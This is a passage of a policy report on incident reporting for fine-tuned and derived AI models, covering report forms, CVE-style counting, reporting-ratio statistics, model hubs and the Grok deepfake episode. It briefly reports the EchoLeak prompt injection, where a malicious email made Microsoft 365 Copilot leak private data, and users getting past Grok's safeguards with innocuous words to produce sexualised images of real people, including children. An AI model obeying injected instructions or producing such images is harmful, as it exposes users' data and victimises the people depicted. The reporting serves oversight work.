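A reporter can complete the OECD's required fields without naming any model. Those fields cover the title, the description, the AI system's role, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could fill in, and they let countries make more fields compulsory.

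FLARE-AI asks for more, but its own sample report shows that a precise field can still mislead. The affected-version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", while the description is about extracting parts of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program that sorted reports by version would not file this one under either of them. The sample also lists ChatGPT, the programming interface and a test page as one system, although developers had asked to know which of these a reporter was using.

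The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems is more like a vehicle or drug report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has fields for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. Those details would identify the contractor's tool exactly, but not the base model inside it.

The doctor could not supply most of this information, and security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that long forms discourage people from reporting. Software could record it instead. Ezell and colleagues explain that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. The hospital's software could similarly store the model file's hash and the system prompt's version with every answer. This only helps while the logs exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and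 both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

Some details will remain uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed template lets reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, and the same options would work for recording a model's parent. The hospital could then name the base model it suspected without presenting a guess as fact.

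Even a detailed report does little to help others if the recipient keeps it private. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. FLARE-AI partly solves this by suggesting recipients based on the model the reporter selects. If the doctor selected the contractor's product, however, the form could suggest the base model's developer only if it had a record of the product's lineage. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data.

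### When several reports describe one event

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is one account, usually a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. Two of the reports cover an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. Their headlines give different figures (54 workers treated in one, 24 sent to hospital in the other), but the database correctly counts them as one incident.

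The database also has a category called a "variant", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced in 2022. Russo and colleagues describe a variant as an event whose causes, harms and system characteristics are similar to those of an incident already in the database. The term does not refer to a version of a model, so "repeat incident" would be a clearer name.

Either meaning can apply without the other. If a patient at a second clinic took methotrexate daily on the advice of the contractor's model, that would be a repeat incident, but it would not involve a second model, because both clinics ran the same file. If the base model's chat version revealed a patient's address, that model would be related to the hospital's, but the incident would not be a repeat of the overdose. An unrelated company's model could also cause a repeat incident if the reasons for its error seemed similar. Editors have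 to judge those reasons from public information, which seldom identifies the model's parent.

### One identifier for shared code

Software security has stricter rules for counting flaws. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives identifiers to publicly disclosed security flaws. Its *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* says the identifiers are meant to let people discussing a flaw be confident they mean the same one.

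The first test in MITRE's older *CVE Counting Rules* is whether each flaw is "independently fixable", meaning that someone could fix it without fixing another. Under a 2024 rule quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a flaw that affects several products gets one CVE identifier if the products are vulnerable because they share the same code. A 2017 mailing-list exchange involving Friese gives the example of gzip, a compression program that many products contain. A flaw in gzip gets one identifier, however many companies have copied the code. If two companies independently make the same mistake in their own code, the flaws generally get separate identifiers.

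These rules would work quite well for some model faults. The contractor's twelve customers run the same file, so an error from the contractor's fine-tuning would get one identifier. If a second contractor had independently weakened the same base model's refusals, that flaw would get its own identifier. An error in the base model would get one identifier covering the base and every derivative that still had the error. Until investigators found the cause, any identifier would have to be provisional, and someone would have to merge or split entries as test results came in.

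So far, the CVE system covers AI products better than it covers models. MITRE's older rules list software, libraries, hardware and file formats among the things that can have a CVE identifier, but not model weights. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. They must be using a narrow definition, because Ezell and colleagues discuss another, CVE-2025-32711, for EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. The identifier is for Microsoft's product, which Microsoft could repair, and nobody can tell from it whether other products built on the same language model have a similar weakness.

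It is also hard to say whether a model is flawed at all. Unlike a program, which either contains a faulty line of code or doesn't, a model might wrongly answer "daily" three times in a hundred. Somebody would have to decide what error rate counts as a flaw, and that rate might reasonably be lower for methotrexate than for a restaurant recommendation. The developer of a closed model may also change the version before anyone can repeat the test.

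### Letting each supplier answer for its own product

A product can contain faulty code that it never runs, so a shared identifier does not show which products are at risk. Software suppliers can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, which lists their product's status for each flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

The format would suit related models. After the overdose, the base model's developer could publish an identifier for the suspected fault, and every company selling a derivative could reply with a notice. The second contractor might start with "under investigation" and change it to "not affected" after testing its fine-tune. Each hospital could then look up its supplier's answer.

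However, a "not affected" notice would give less assurance for a model than for a program, because it would rest on tests alone. It should include the file's hash, the prompts, the system prompt and the number of attempts. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 attempts, its true error rate on those prompts could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 such questions a month could give about 30 wrong answers.

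FLARE-AI can produce reports in VEX format, but Longpre and colleagues name only three statuses for them: exploited, investigating and remediated. None of these means "not affected", which is the answer most suppliers whose models don't have the fault would want to give. VEX also depends on a supplier to answer, and there may be nobody responsible for doing so for an abandoned fine-tune that people still download.

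### Grouping by wording or by remedy

Before anyone can count failures, someone has to decide which reports describe the same kind. Editors of the AI Incident Database match new reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues built software to help them. It works in four steps:

1. Join the report's title and description, and do the same for every incident in the database.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding.
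3. Measure how similar the report's numbers are to each incident's.
4. Rank the incidents by similarity, so that an editor can check the likeliest matches first.

Language models trained to compare sentences were better at recognising reports of the same fault than methods based on matching words. Including full descriptions as well as titles raised the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, and the length of the descriptions made little difference. The scores also improved with more training examples.

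This is encouraging for sorting news coverage, where articles about one event tend to mention the same company, place and injury. Recognising one fault across different events is harder. Like methotrexate, alendronate, a drug for weak bones, is often taken weekly. Reports of daily doses of the two drugs could result from the same muddled training data but have few words in common. Two reports about methotrexate could look almost identical even though one error came from fine-tuning and the other from software that cut off the answer.

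Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem with two accidents in the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database that recorded only the vehicle and the injuries might group them together.

Another approach is to group failures by what would fix them. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study when a developer has tested a system enough to release it. That depends on how likely the next test is to uncover a new kind of failure, so they need to define "new". One definition they suggest is that a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have dealt with it.

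Applied to incident reports, this would group two failures together if one fix would deal with both. It resembles the CVE question about independent fixes, but does not require the failures to share code. It could link events that look different, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki takeover, if one change to OpenAI's training would prevent both.

The result of the test depends on which fix the analyst considers. Correcting the clinic letters and repeating the fine-tuning would help only the contractor's customers. A filter that blocked any advice to take methotrexate daily for arthritis would stop the error in every model, related or not, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that all those models had one fault. The test therefore works better with fixes that remove a cause than with filters that block a symptom. It also requires some idea of the cause, which early reports rarely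 provide.

In their main experiments, Li, Hays and colleagues grouped failures by wording instead. They used 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents, of which 1,033 had scored poorly. A language model described what went wrong, and software sorted the descriptions into 538 groups, an average of fewer than two failed sessions per group. Groups that small may be right for finding new failures before release, but analysts looking for patterns in incident reports would have very few reports in each group to count.

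### Counting for one variant and for the whole family

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators gather individual users' reports and analyse them together to find problems after an AI system's release, as Longpre and colleagues describe. Drug regulators already do this with a measure called the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares how large a share of one drug's reports concern a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. For AI models, the formula would be

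PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)],

where:

- a is the number of reports of the failure for the model being checked;
- b is the number of reports of any other problem for that model;
- c is the number of reports of the failure for the comparison models;
- d is the number of reports of any other problem for the comparison models.

A PRR of 1 means the failure makes up the same share of reports in both groups. A common screen flags combinations with a PRR of at least 2 and at least 3 reports of the failure. Some regulators add a statistical test for chance.

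The choice of what to check matters a great deal when models are related. Two invented cases illustrate this, each with ten variants of one base model and 1,000 reports on every variant. In the first, a particular failure accounts for 1% of reports on unrelated models. One variant has 50 reports of it and the other nine have 10 each. In the second, the failure accounts for 0.05% of reports on unrelated models, and each of the ten variants has 2 reports of it.

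| Case | What the analyst checks | Reports of the failure | Share of its reports | Share for unrelated models | PRR | Passes the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The variant with 50 reports | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 5 | Yes |
| First | All ten variants together | 140 of 10,000 | 1.4% | 1% | 1.4 | No |
| Second | Any one variant | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4 | No, too few reports |
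| Second | All ten variants together | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4 | Yes |

In the first case, the nine ordinary variants dilute the signal from the faulty one. An analyst who knew only the base model's name would see a PRR of 1.4 and probably look no further. In the second case, every variant has four times the usual share of reports, but each contractor sees just two reports and has no reason to worry. Only someone who knows that the ten variants are related can add the reports up. Analysts therefore need to run the screen both on each variant and on all variants of the base model together.

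The first pattern suggests a fault specific to one variant and the second suggests a shared fault, but neither is proof. The ten variants in the second case might have the same error because their makers all used the same quantization program. If the records allow it, analysts could also group reports by precision, host or fine-tuning data, much as the Eprex investigators compared syringe stoppers.

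Comparing one variant with every other model in the database partly hides a shared fault, because the comparison group includes the variant's siblings. Suppose the database in the second case also has 10,000 reports on unrelated models, 5 of them about this failure. Including the other nine variants adds 18 reports of the failure to the comparison group, which raises its share from 0.05% to 23 in 19,000, or 0.12%. The variant's PRR falls from 4 to about 1.7, below the threshold, even though its own reports have not changed. Leaving siblings out avoids this problem, but does not help if the unrelated models make the same mistake, as models from different companies often do.

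### False alarms, user numbers and publicity

Any screen will flag some sound models by chance. In the second case, a variant with only the ordinary share of failures would have half a report on average. If reports arrive independently, about 1.4% of such variants would still have three or more, enough to be flagged. That rate may be tolerable for a single check, but a database covering 200 variants and 50 similarly rare failures would involve 10,000 checks and produce about 140 false alarms.

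Pooling reports from related models adds checks, but it can also produce much stronger evidence. Ten ordinary variants would have about 5 reports of the failure between them. The chance that they would have 20 or more is roughly 1 in 3 million, so that result would stand out even among 10,000 checks. Two reports on one variant would not stand out, since about 9% of ordinary variants would have at least that many.

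Analysts should choose the groups before looking at the failures. Ten variants can form 1,023 groups, and someone who tried them all would very likely find one that looked alarming. Analysts can base sensible groups on lineage records or, if those are missing, on comparisons of the variants' weights or answers.

Each weekly check of the database adds another chance of a false alarm. Li, Hays and colleagues address a similar problem in testing, where a developer who keeps checking whether it is complete might stop at a misleadingly good moment. Their method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, designed to hold however often the developer checks. The limit held throughout in 97.3% of repeated trials on the coding sessions, compared with a target of at least 95%. Statisticians could apply related techniques to incoming incident reports,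 though to answer a different question.

Analysts can calculate the PRR without knowing how many people use each model, but for the same reason it can't measure how often users encounter the failure. Complaints about other problems can also distort it. If the variant with 50 reports of the dosing failure became slow and received 4,000 complaints about delays, the dosing failure's share of reports would fall from 5% to 1% and its PRR from 5 to 1, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before. Dividing failures by the number of queries would avoid this distortion, but only for models that a developer serves itself.

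Publicity instead raises the ratio. Suppose a variant has 10 reports of dosing errors among 1,000, the usual 1%. A newspaper then covers the methotrexate case and names the model, and 40 users report similar errors that they had noticed earlier and ignored. Dosing errors now account for 50 of 1,040 reports and the PRR is 4.8, although the model has not changed. Users of an equally faulty model that the newspaper did not name may never think to report its errors.

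Databases built from news coverage are especially prone to this problem. Counting incidents instead of articles helps, because ten articles about one overdose then count once. Removing duplicates also helps, and FLARE-AI makes this easier by giving each report an identifier that stays the same wherever the reporter sends it. Analysts can also recalculate the PRR using only reports from before the story appeared. If the variant still stands out, the story cannot be the reason. After a first overdose there may be too few earlier reports to do this, and then someone has to test the models directly.

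## What can be done when the weights are public?

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask a model hub (a public library of models, such as Hugging Face) to stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded will still work. Anyone who finds a fault in a modified copy can tell the base model's developer, but is seldom required to. Hubs are well placed to pass warnings between developers and the people who use or modify their models, but they cannot see copies on private machines, including the hospital's.

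### How many copies there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, compared with the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues studied in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama, and Google's models have 82,506. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

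In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) put Qwen's share of new derivatives in February 2026 at 69% and Llama's at 11%. They counted only models whose publishers had named a parent model, and left out copies repackaged to run on personal computers.

Most lineages are short. Laufer and colleagues' counts imply that 40,922 (21%) of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent also had a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) had a recorded great-grandparent.

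Quantized copies are harder to count, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured their share of downloads, which rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

A repackaged copy can be more popular than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million for a compressed copy from another publisher. These counts include automatic and repeated downloads, so the gap in actual users may be smaller. Even so, a warning only on DeepSeek's page would probably have missed many of the people running its model.

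### Telling the developer about a fault

Suppose the contractor tests the base model after the methotrexate overdose and finds that it also answers "daily". The EU's AI Act does not clearly require the contractor to tell the base model's developer, because the contractor's fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute. The contractor also may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face gives each model a public discussion page, but the developer may not read it, and posting a way around a model's safeguards there would reveal it to everyone. The contractor can report privately through a form such as FLARE-AI if it knows which model it started from.

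A notice is more useful if it shows that the fault is in the base model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. They propose this mainly to decide who is legally responsible, but the developer could also use the results to see whether it has anything to fix.

Legal liability could give the contractor a reason to run the tests. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. Under it, a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but is not liable for defects outside the part it changed. A contractor that could trace the overdose to the base model might avoid paying for it, and would want the developer to know. If the tests suggested that its own clinic letters were the cause, it would have a reason to keep the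 results to itself.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, recommend voluntary guidance for modifiers and original developers. Modifiers would use only base models whose developers accept incident reports, and would promptly report any incident involving a modified version. Developers would encourage these reports and number their versions clearly. The paper also lists a legal duty to report incidents to the original developer as an option, but does not recommend imposing it on modifiers in general.

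A developer could also make reporting a condition of its licence, but the licences on derivatives might soon omit it. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Derivatives of Gemma models that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that requirement. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, but someone who downloads the derivative would see only the new licence.

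### Telling the people who run copies

A warning from the developer is harder to deliver, because the developer has no list of users. Download counts are a poor substitute. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and run a large service from that copy, while automated software may download the same file repeatedly. The hospital's contractor would count as one download of the base model, and its twelve customers might not be counted at all.

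The developer could ask everyone who has built on its model to warn their own users. If half of these makers passed the warning on at each step, it would reach all makers of direct fine-tunes, half of those in the next generation and a quarter in the one after. But about four in five recorded fine-tunes are only one step from their base, so long chains are a smaller problem than missing records. Most models on Hugging Face name no parent, so the developer cannot identify everyone it would need to warn.

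People who get the warning still have to update their own versions, because existing fine-tunes keep the old weights when a developer corrects the base model. The contractor would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version, quantize the result, test it and send a new file to twelve customers. Makers of adapters would have to retrain them too. If the maker of a public fine-tune has lost interest, perhaps nobody will do this work.

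### What model hubs can do

A model hub can add a warning to a model's page, contact the makers of derivatives, restrict downloads or remove the file. None of these measures reaches everyone running the model.

| Hub's action | Whom or what it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Put a warning on the model's page | People who visit the page | Software that downloads the file automatically, and people who already have it |
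| Message the makers of listed derivatives | Makers who named the parent | Derivatives with no parent link or a wrong one |
| Gate the model, so that users must accept conditions first | New users, some of whom leave contact details | Earlier downloads and ungated copies |
| Remove the model | New downloads from that page | Existing copies and copies on other pages |
| Block files with the same hash | Exact copies that someone tries to upload again | Any copy with even one changed weight |

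Gating could give a developer something like the carmakers' lists of owners, but few downloads go through it. In Longpre and colleagues' data, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models that also required users to share information about themselves made up 1.2%.

Hugging Face has used both gating and removal. In June 2022, it first restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is full of racist abuse. The problem came from the fine-tuning data, so Hugging Face had no reason to remove the base model, GPT-J. If a base model had a fault, a hub would have to decide whether to act against thousands of untested derivatives. A warning would be easier to justify than removal, for the same reason that the US Food and Drug Administration warned about far more painkillers than it asked companies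 to withdraw.

Hubs might also reach people through the software that runs models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reports that the core team behind llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Such a program could regularly download a list of hashes of files with known faults and warn the user before loading one. The check could run on the hospital's own machine, so the hospital would not have to tell anyone which model it used. The list would include the contractor's private file only if the contractor or one of its customers added it.

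### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawing a model can achieve. Its developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the dataset that he suspected were child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wherever feasible, unless the models had added safety measures.

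That is about one suspected entry in every 1.8 million. Thiel thought the material had probably influenced the model, but did not claim that it explained most of the model's ability to produce abusive images, since the model could also combine what it had learned from separate pictures of children and of adult sexual activity. The dataset was therefore good evidence that the model and its derivatives came from contaminated training data, but weaker evidence about how each would behave.

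LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it within days. In August 2024, it released a version with 2,236 links removed, in a form that let people who still had the old dataset find and delete the same links. Removing the links did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old dataset.

The New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, where it had published the model in 2022, at the end of August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. The company told the Associated Press that this was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Anyone who had built on the model would not have learned from that statement that they had a safety reason to check their own version.

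Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 soon replaced the original on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A page called stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second with 2.4%, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive had 1.1%. Both must be re-uploads, since the model was already nearly two years old in August 2024. Together they had a larger share than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

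Removing the original also left its derivatives in circulation, and it took away the obvious place to post a warning for their makers. A hub could keep that place by deleting the file but leaving the page up, with the reason for the removal and links to the known derivatives.

Investigators also need an authentic copy of a withdrawn model to test whether its derivatives inherited a fault. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit the original versions of their models. A developer that did not take part could face a legal presumption that its base model was at fault, which it could rebut with evidence. They also suggest a voluntary registry for modified models. The repository would have made it easier to test Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway removed it, and the registry would have helped people find its derivatives.

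### Models made to depict real people

Some people make variants specifically to cause harm. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models, for variants made to produce pictures of particular real people. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. About 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the variants' descriptions suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images.

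Many of these variants are adapters for Stable Diffusion or a newer image model, Flux. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The study counted models and downloads, so it does not show how many images people made or how many victims knew about them.

Here the adapter makes the likeness possible, and the base model alone might not be able to depict an Instagram user with a small following. Notifying the base model's developer would therefore do little for a victim. The hub could help much more by removing the adapter and looking for others that depict the same person.

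The hubs' terms already prohibited such models when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai went further and banned all models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If hubs exchanged hashes of the files they removed, they could at least catch exact copies.

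### Who should report?

The duty to report could reasonably fall on the original developer, the modifier, the host or the organisation that uses the model. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only from the original developers. Hacker and Holweg's economic argument for regulating these companies is that one developer can usually reduce a risk at its source more cheaply than a thousand customers can each deal with it later. This argument works well for base-model faults that the developer knows about, but with open weights the developer may never hear of the overdose. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the developer duties they consider, including monitoring modifications and vetting customers, would be impractical for open models.

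The modifier knows what it changed and can usually test both versions. Williams and colleagues expect that some modifiers will eventually need legal duties, and suggest three questions to decide which:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly weaken its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Did the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer?

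If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others was yes, the modifier would have to register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk. These questions would cover someone who deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals, but probably not the hospital's contractor, which did not deliberately weaken anything and had no warning that its letters might cause a dosing error.

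Hacker and Holweg would count more modifiers as providers under the AI Act. They would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a structured check of who might be harmed and how. If the check revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it had used. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then generates text falsely accusing someone of a crime. They consider this a substantial modification because the company could have foreseen the danger from the data.

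The contractor might well count as a provider under Hacker and Holweg's proposed test, since medical data carries obvious risks. But it would not have to report the overdose under the rules for general-purpose models, because the proposal would apply the incident-reporting duty only if the modification affected systemic risk.

Hosts include hubs and companies that rent out models. Williams and colleagues leave the duties of hosts to future research. Hacker and Holweg want hosts to have duties like those EU law places on online platforms, including ways for people to flag harm and for hosts to respond. A company that rents out a model can see how customers use it and switch it off. A hub sees only the files, so it could pass on a report about the overdose but could not have discovered it.

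Of these organisations, only the hospital sees what happened to the patient. It can report the harm to the contractor and a regulator, but it cannot be expected to know whether the base model was responsible. Reporting is therefore most likely to fail at the contractor, because only the contractor can connect the patient's case to the base model's developer and the eleven other clinics, and neither proposal clearly requires it to do so.

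Williams and colleagues want regulators to examine real cases of harm to see whether modified models caused them before imposing duties on modifiers. They say verified examples are scarce, partly because news coverage rarely establishes whether someone had modified the model. Their caution is reasonable, but most incident forms have no question about modifications either. Unless that changes, regulators could wait a long time for the evidence.

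### Would reporting duties deter volunteers?

The main objection to putting duties on modifiers is that compliance would cost a volunteer or a start-up proportionately more than a large company. Williams and colleagues warn that small developers might ignore the rules or give up, and that regulators would struggle to supervise so many of them. Many modifiers also know too little about the base model to judge its risks.

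In Longpre and colleagues' data, models published by individuals accounted for 38.7% of open-model downloads in 2025, slightly more than the 37.0% for companies. Deterring individuals from publishing could do real damage, but exempting all of them would leave out the largest group of publishers by downloads.

Reporting duties might also be followed mainly by conscientious people. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's list of trending models included a compressed version of Qwen-Image-2.1 that had "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose is unlikely to report that it produces harmful images.

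One option is to exempt models that few people use. Longpre and colleagues left out every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed about 55% of the models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of downloads. A similar threshold would spare most hobbyists and lose little coverage. A much higher one would be riskier. The deepfake models averaged about 430 downloads each, so a threshold of 1,000 would probably have exempted most of them, even though together they had nearly 15 million downloads. The contractor's file has no public downloads, so a rule that exempts little-used models would still need to cover those that companies sell for medical and other high-stakes uses.

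Voluntary reporting channels are another possibility. They place little burden on volunteers, and regulators could use them to find out what information modifiers can provide. Williams and colleagues doubt that enough modifiers would take part, because there are so many of them and some have few resources.

The burden of a reporting duty also depends on what it requires. Most of the burden that concerns Williams and colleagues comes from demanding tasks, such as producing a structured argument that a model is safe. Forwarding a fault report to the base model's developer could take a few minutes. Hacker and Holweg suggest that small companies use templates and a simple check of likely consequences, while remaining as liable for harm as large ones. Some small companies might then avoid reporting for fear of being sued, even if the form were short.

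Placing duties on hubs would avoid most of these problems for public models. There are few large hubs, and they already have the files, links to parent models and a way to contact publishers. A hub could be required to forward fault reports, keep a page for every model it removes and notify the makers of listed derivatives about faults. Volunteers would only have to read their messages. A hub worried about penalties might remove sound models as soon as anyone complained, so a duty to pass on warnings would be safer than a duty to remove everything related to a faulty model.

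A duty on hubs would not cover the contractor, which sells its file privately. Its customers could instead set their own requirements when they buy the model. The hospital's contract, for example, could require the contractor to name the base model, keep a list of everyone who has the file, and tell all of them when any one reports a fault.

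## When should a failure in one country count in another?

A failure abroad is strong evidence about a local product if one deployment serves both countries. It is weaker evidence if they share only a model's weights, and may be irrelevant if they share only a product name. Drug and device makers must report some foreign events to regulators at home, but AI law has only partial equivalents. When the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images in January 2026, officials in many countries responded, but they seem to have relied more on the same journalists and campaigners than on one another.

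### Same deployment, same weights or same name

Suppose the methotrexate overdose had happened at a clinic abroad, and the hospital's own regulator had read about it in the news.

If the contractor served both customers from one server, with one system prompt, the overdose would be a failure of the product the hospital uses. The regulator would only need to find out whether local doctors ask similar questions, without testing whether the hospital's model had inherited the fault.

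If the foreign clinic ran the same weights with a French system prompt and no output filter, the overdose would show that the weights can produce the error under those conditions. To find out whether the hospital's filter catches it, someone would have to put the clinic's question to the hospital's deployment in each language the doctors use, because a filter that works in English may miss a wrong dose in French. If the French prompt caused the error, the hospital might not have the problem.

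When two products share only a name, the first step is to find out which model each one used. Grok's image feature ran on three models in under a year, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It started with another company's model in August 2024, then Grok's developer, xAI, switched to its own model, Aurora, that December and to Grok Imagine in July 2025. A foreign complaint about "Grok's images" from November 2024 would therefore not have been evidence about xAI's own image models. Companies also release updates in stages, so two countries can have different versions on the same day.

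### What Grok produced

By late 2025, people could use Grok Imagine through a private chat inside the social network X, through the separate Grok app and website, or by addressing the @Grok account in an X thread, where it replied in public. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people.

Within days, users were getting @Grok to undress real people in images, including children. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that these users got past the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old.

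Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made differ partly because they count different things. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which was at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, included men and children and estimated about 3 million over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the nonprofit used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of apparent children corresponds to only about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

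These figures cover images on X. When the Canadian commissioner asked for a count from the separate app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. An official who saw only those domestic reports would have had little idea of the scale.

### Who acted, and when

By early February, officials in 14 countries and the EU had responded to Grok's sexualised deepfakes, according to a Reuters list in The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the sexualised images. The table gives the main actions and their dates.

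| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Ordered X to take the images down and report back within 72 hours |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general | Demanded answers from xAI |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened two complaints, against X and xAI |
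| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors and the UK privacy regulator | Raided X's Paris office; opened an investigation |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Announced an inquiry covering people across the EU |
| 26 March | Amsterdam District Court | Banned Grok from undressing people without consent |
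| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that both companies had broken privacy law |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued several of Elon Musk's companies |

The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, more than ten months after it began. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X had assessed Grok in none of the three annual risk reports it had filed under that law. She argues that X should have included Grok because each form of it was either part of X's service or a related system.

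### Restrictions that differed by product and country

xAI's restrictions reached different versions of Grok at different times. On 8 January, it limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers and blocked the account from answering requests for sexualised images of real people. By the Canadian commissioner's account, that block reached the private chat, the app and the website only on 14 January. For six days, then, the same image model ran with two sets of safeguards, and a test of @Grok would have been a poor guide to the app.

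On 14 January, X said in a statement quoted by DW that it had stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothes. It said it would also block users from generating such images in X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not name the jurisdictions, so an official who wanted to know whether local users were covered had to ask or test. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website, and journalists at The Verge could still edit images the next day. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open.

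The companies' lawyers later told the Amsterdam court that stricter safeguards on images of real people had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. In its *Interim Judgement* (2026), the court asked why these measures seemed to cover the website and the chat inside X but not the app. In November, Virginia alleged that people could still make such images through the app and website after X's January announcement.

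Blocking by country is also weak here because it depends on the user's location, and the victim may live somewhere else. The Dutch order protects people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch foundation that brought the case, argues that Grok must therefore drop the function everywhere, since Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. That is the winning side's interpretation, but it is hard to see how blocking users by location could satisfy the order. The penalty for violating the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

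### Did authorities use one another's findings?

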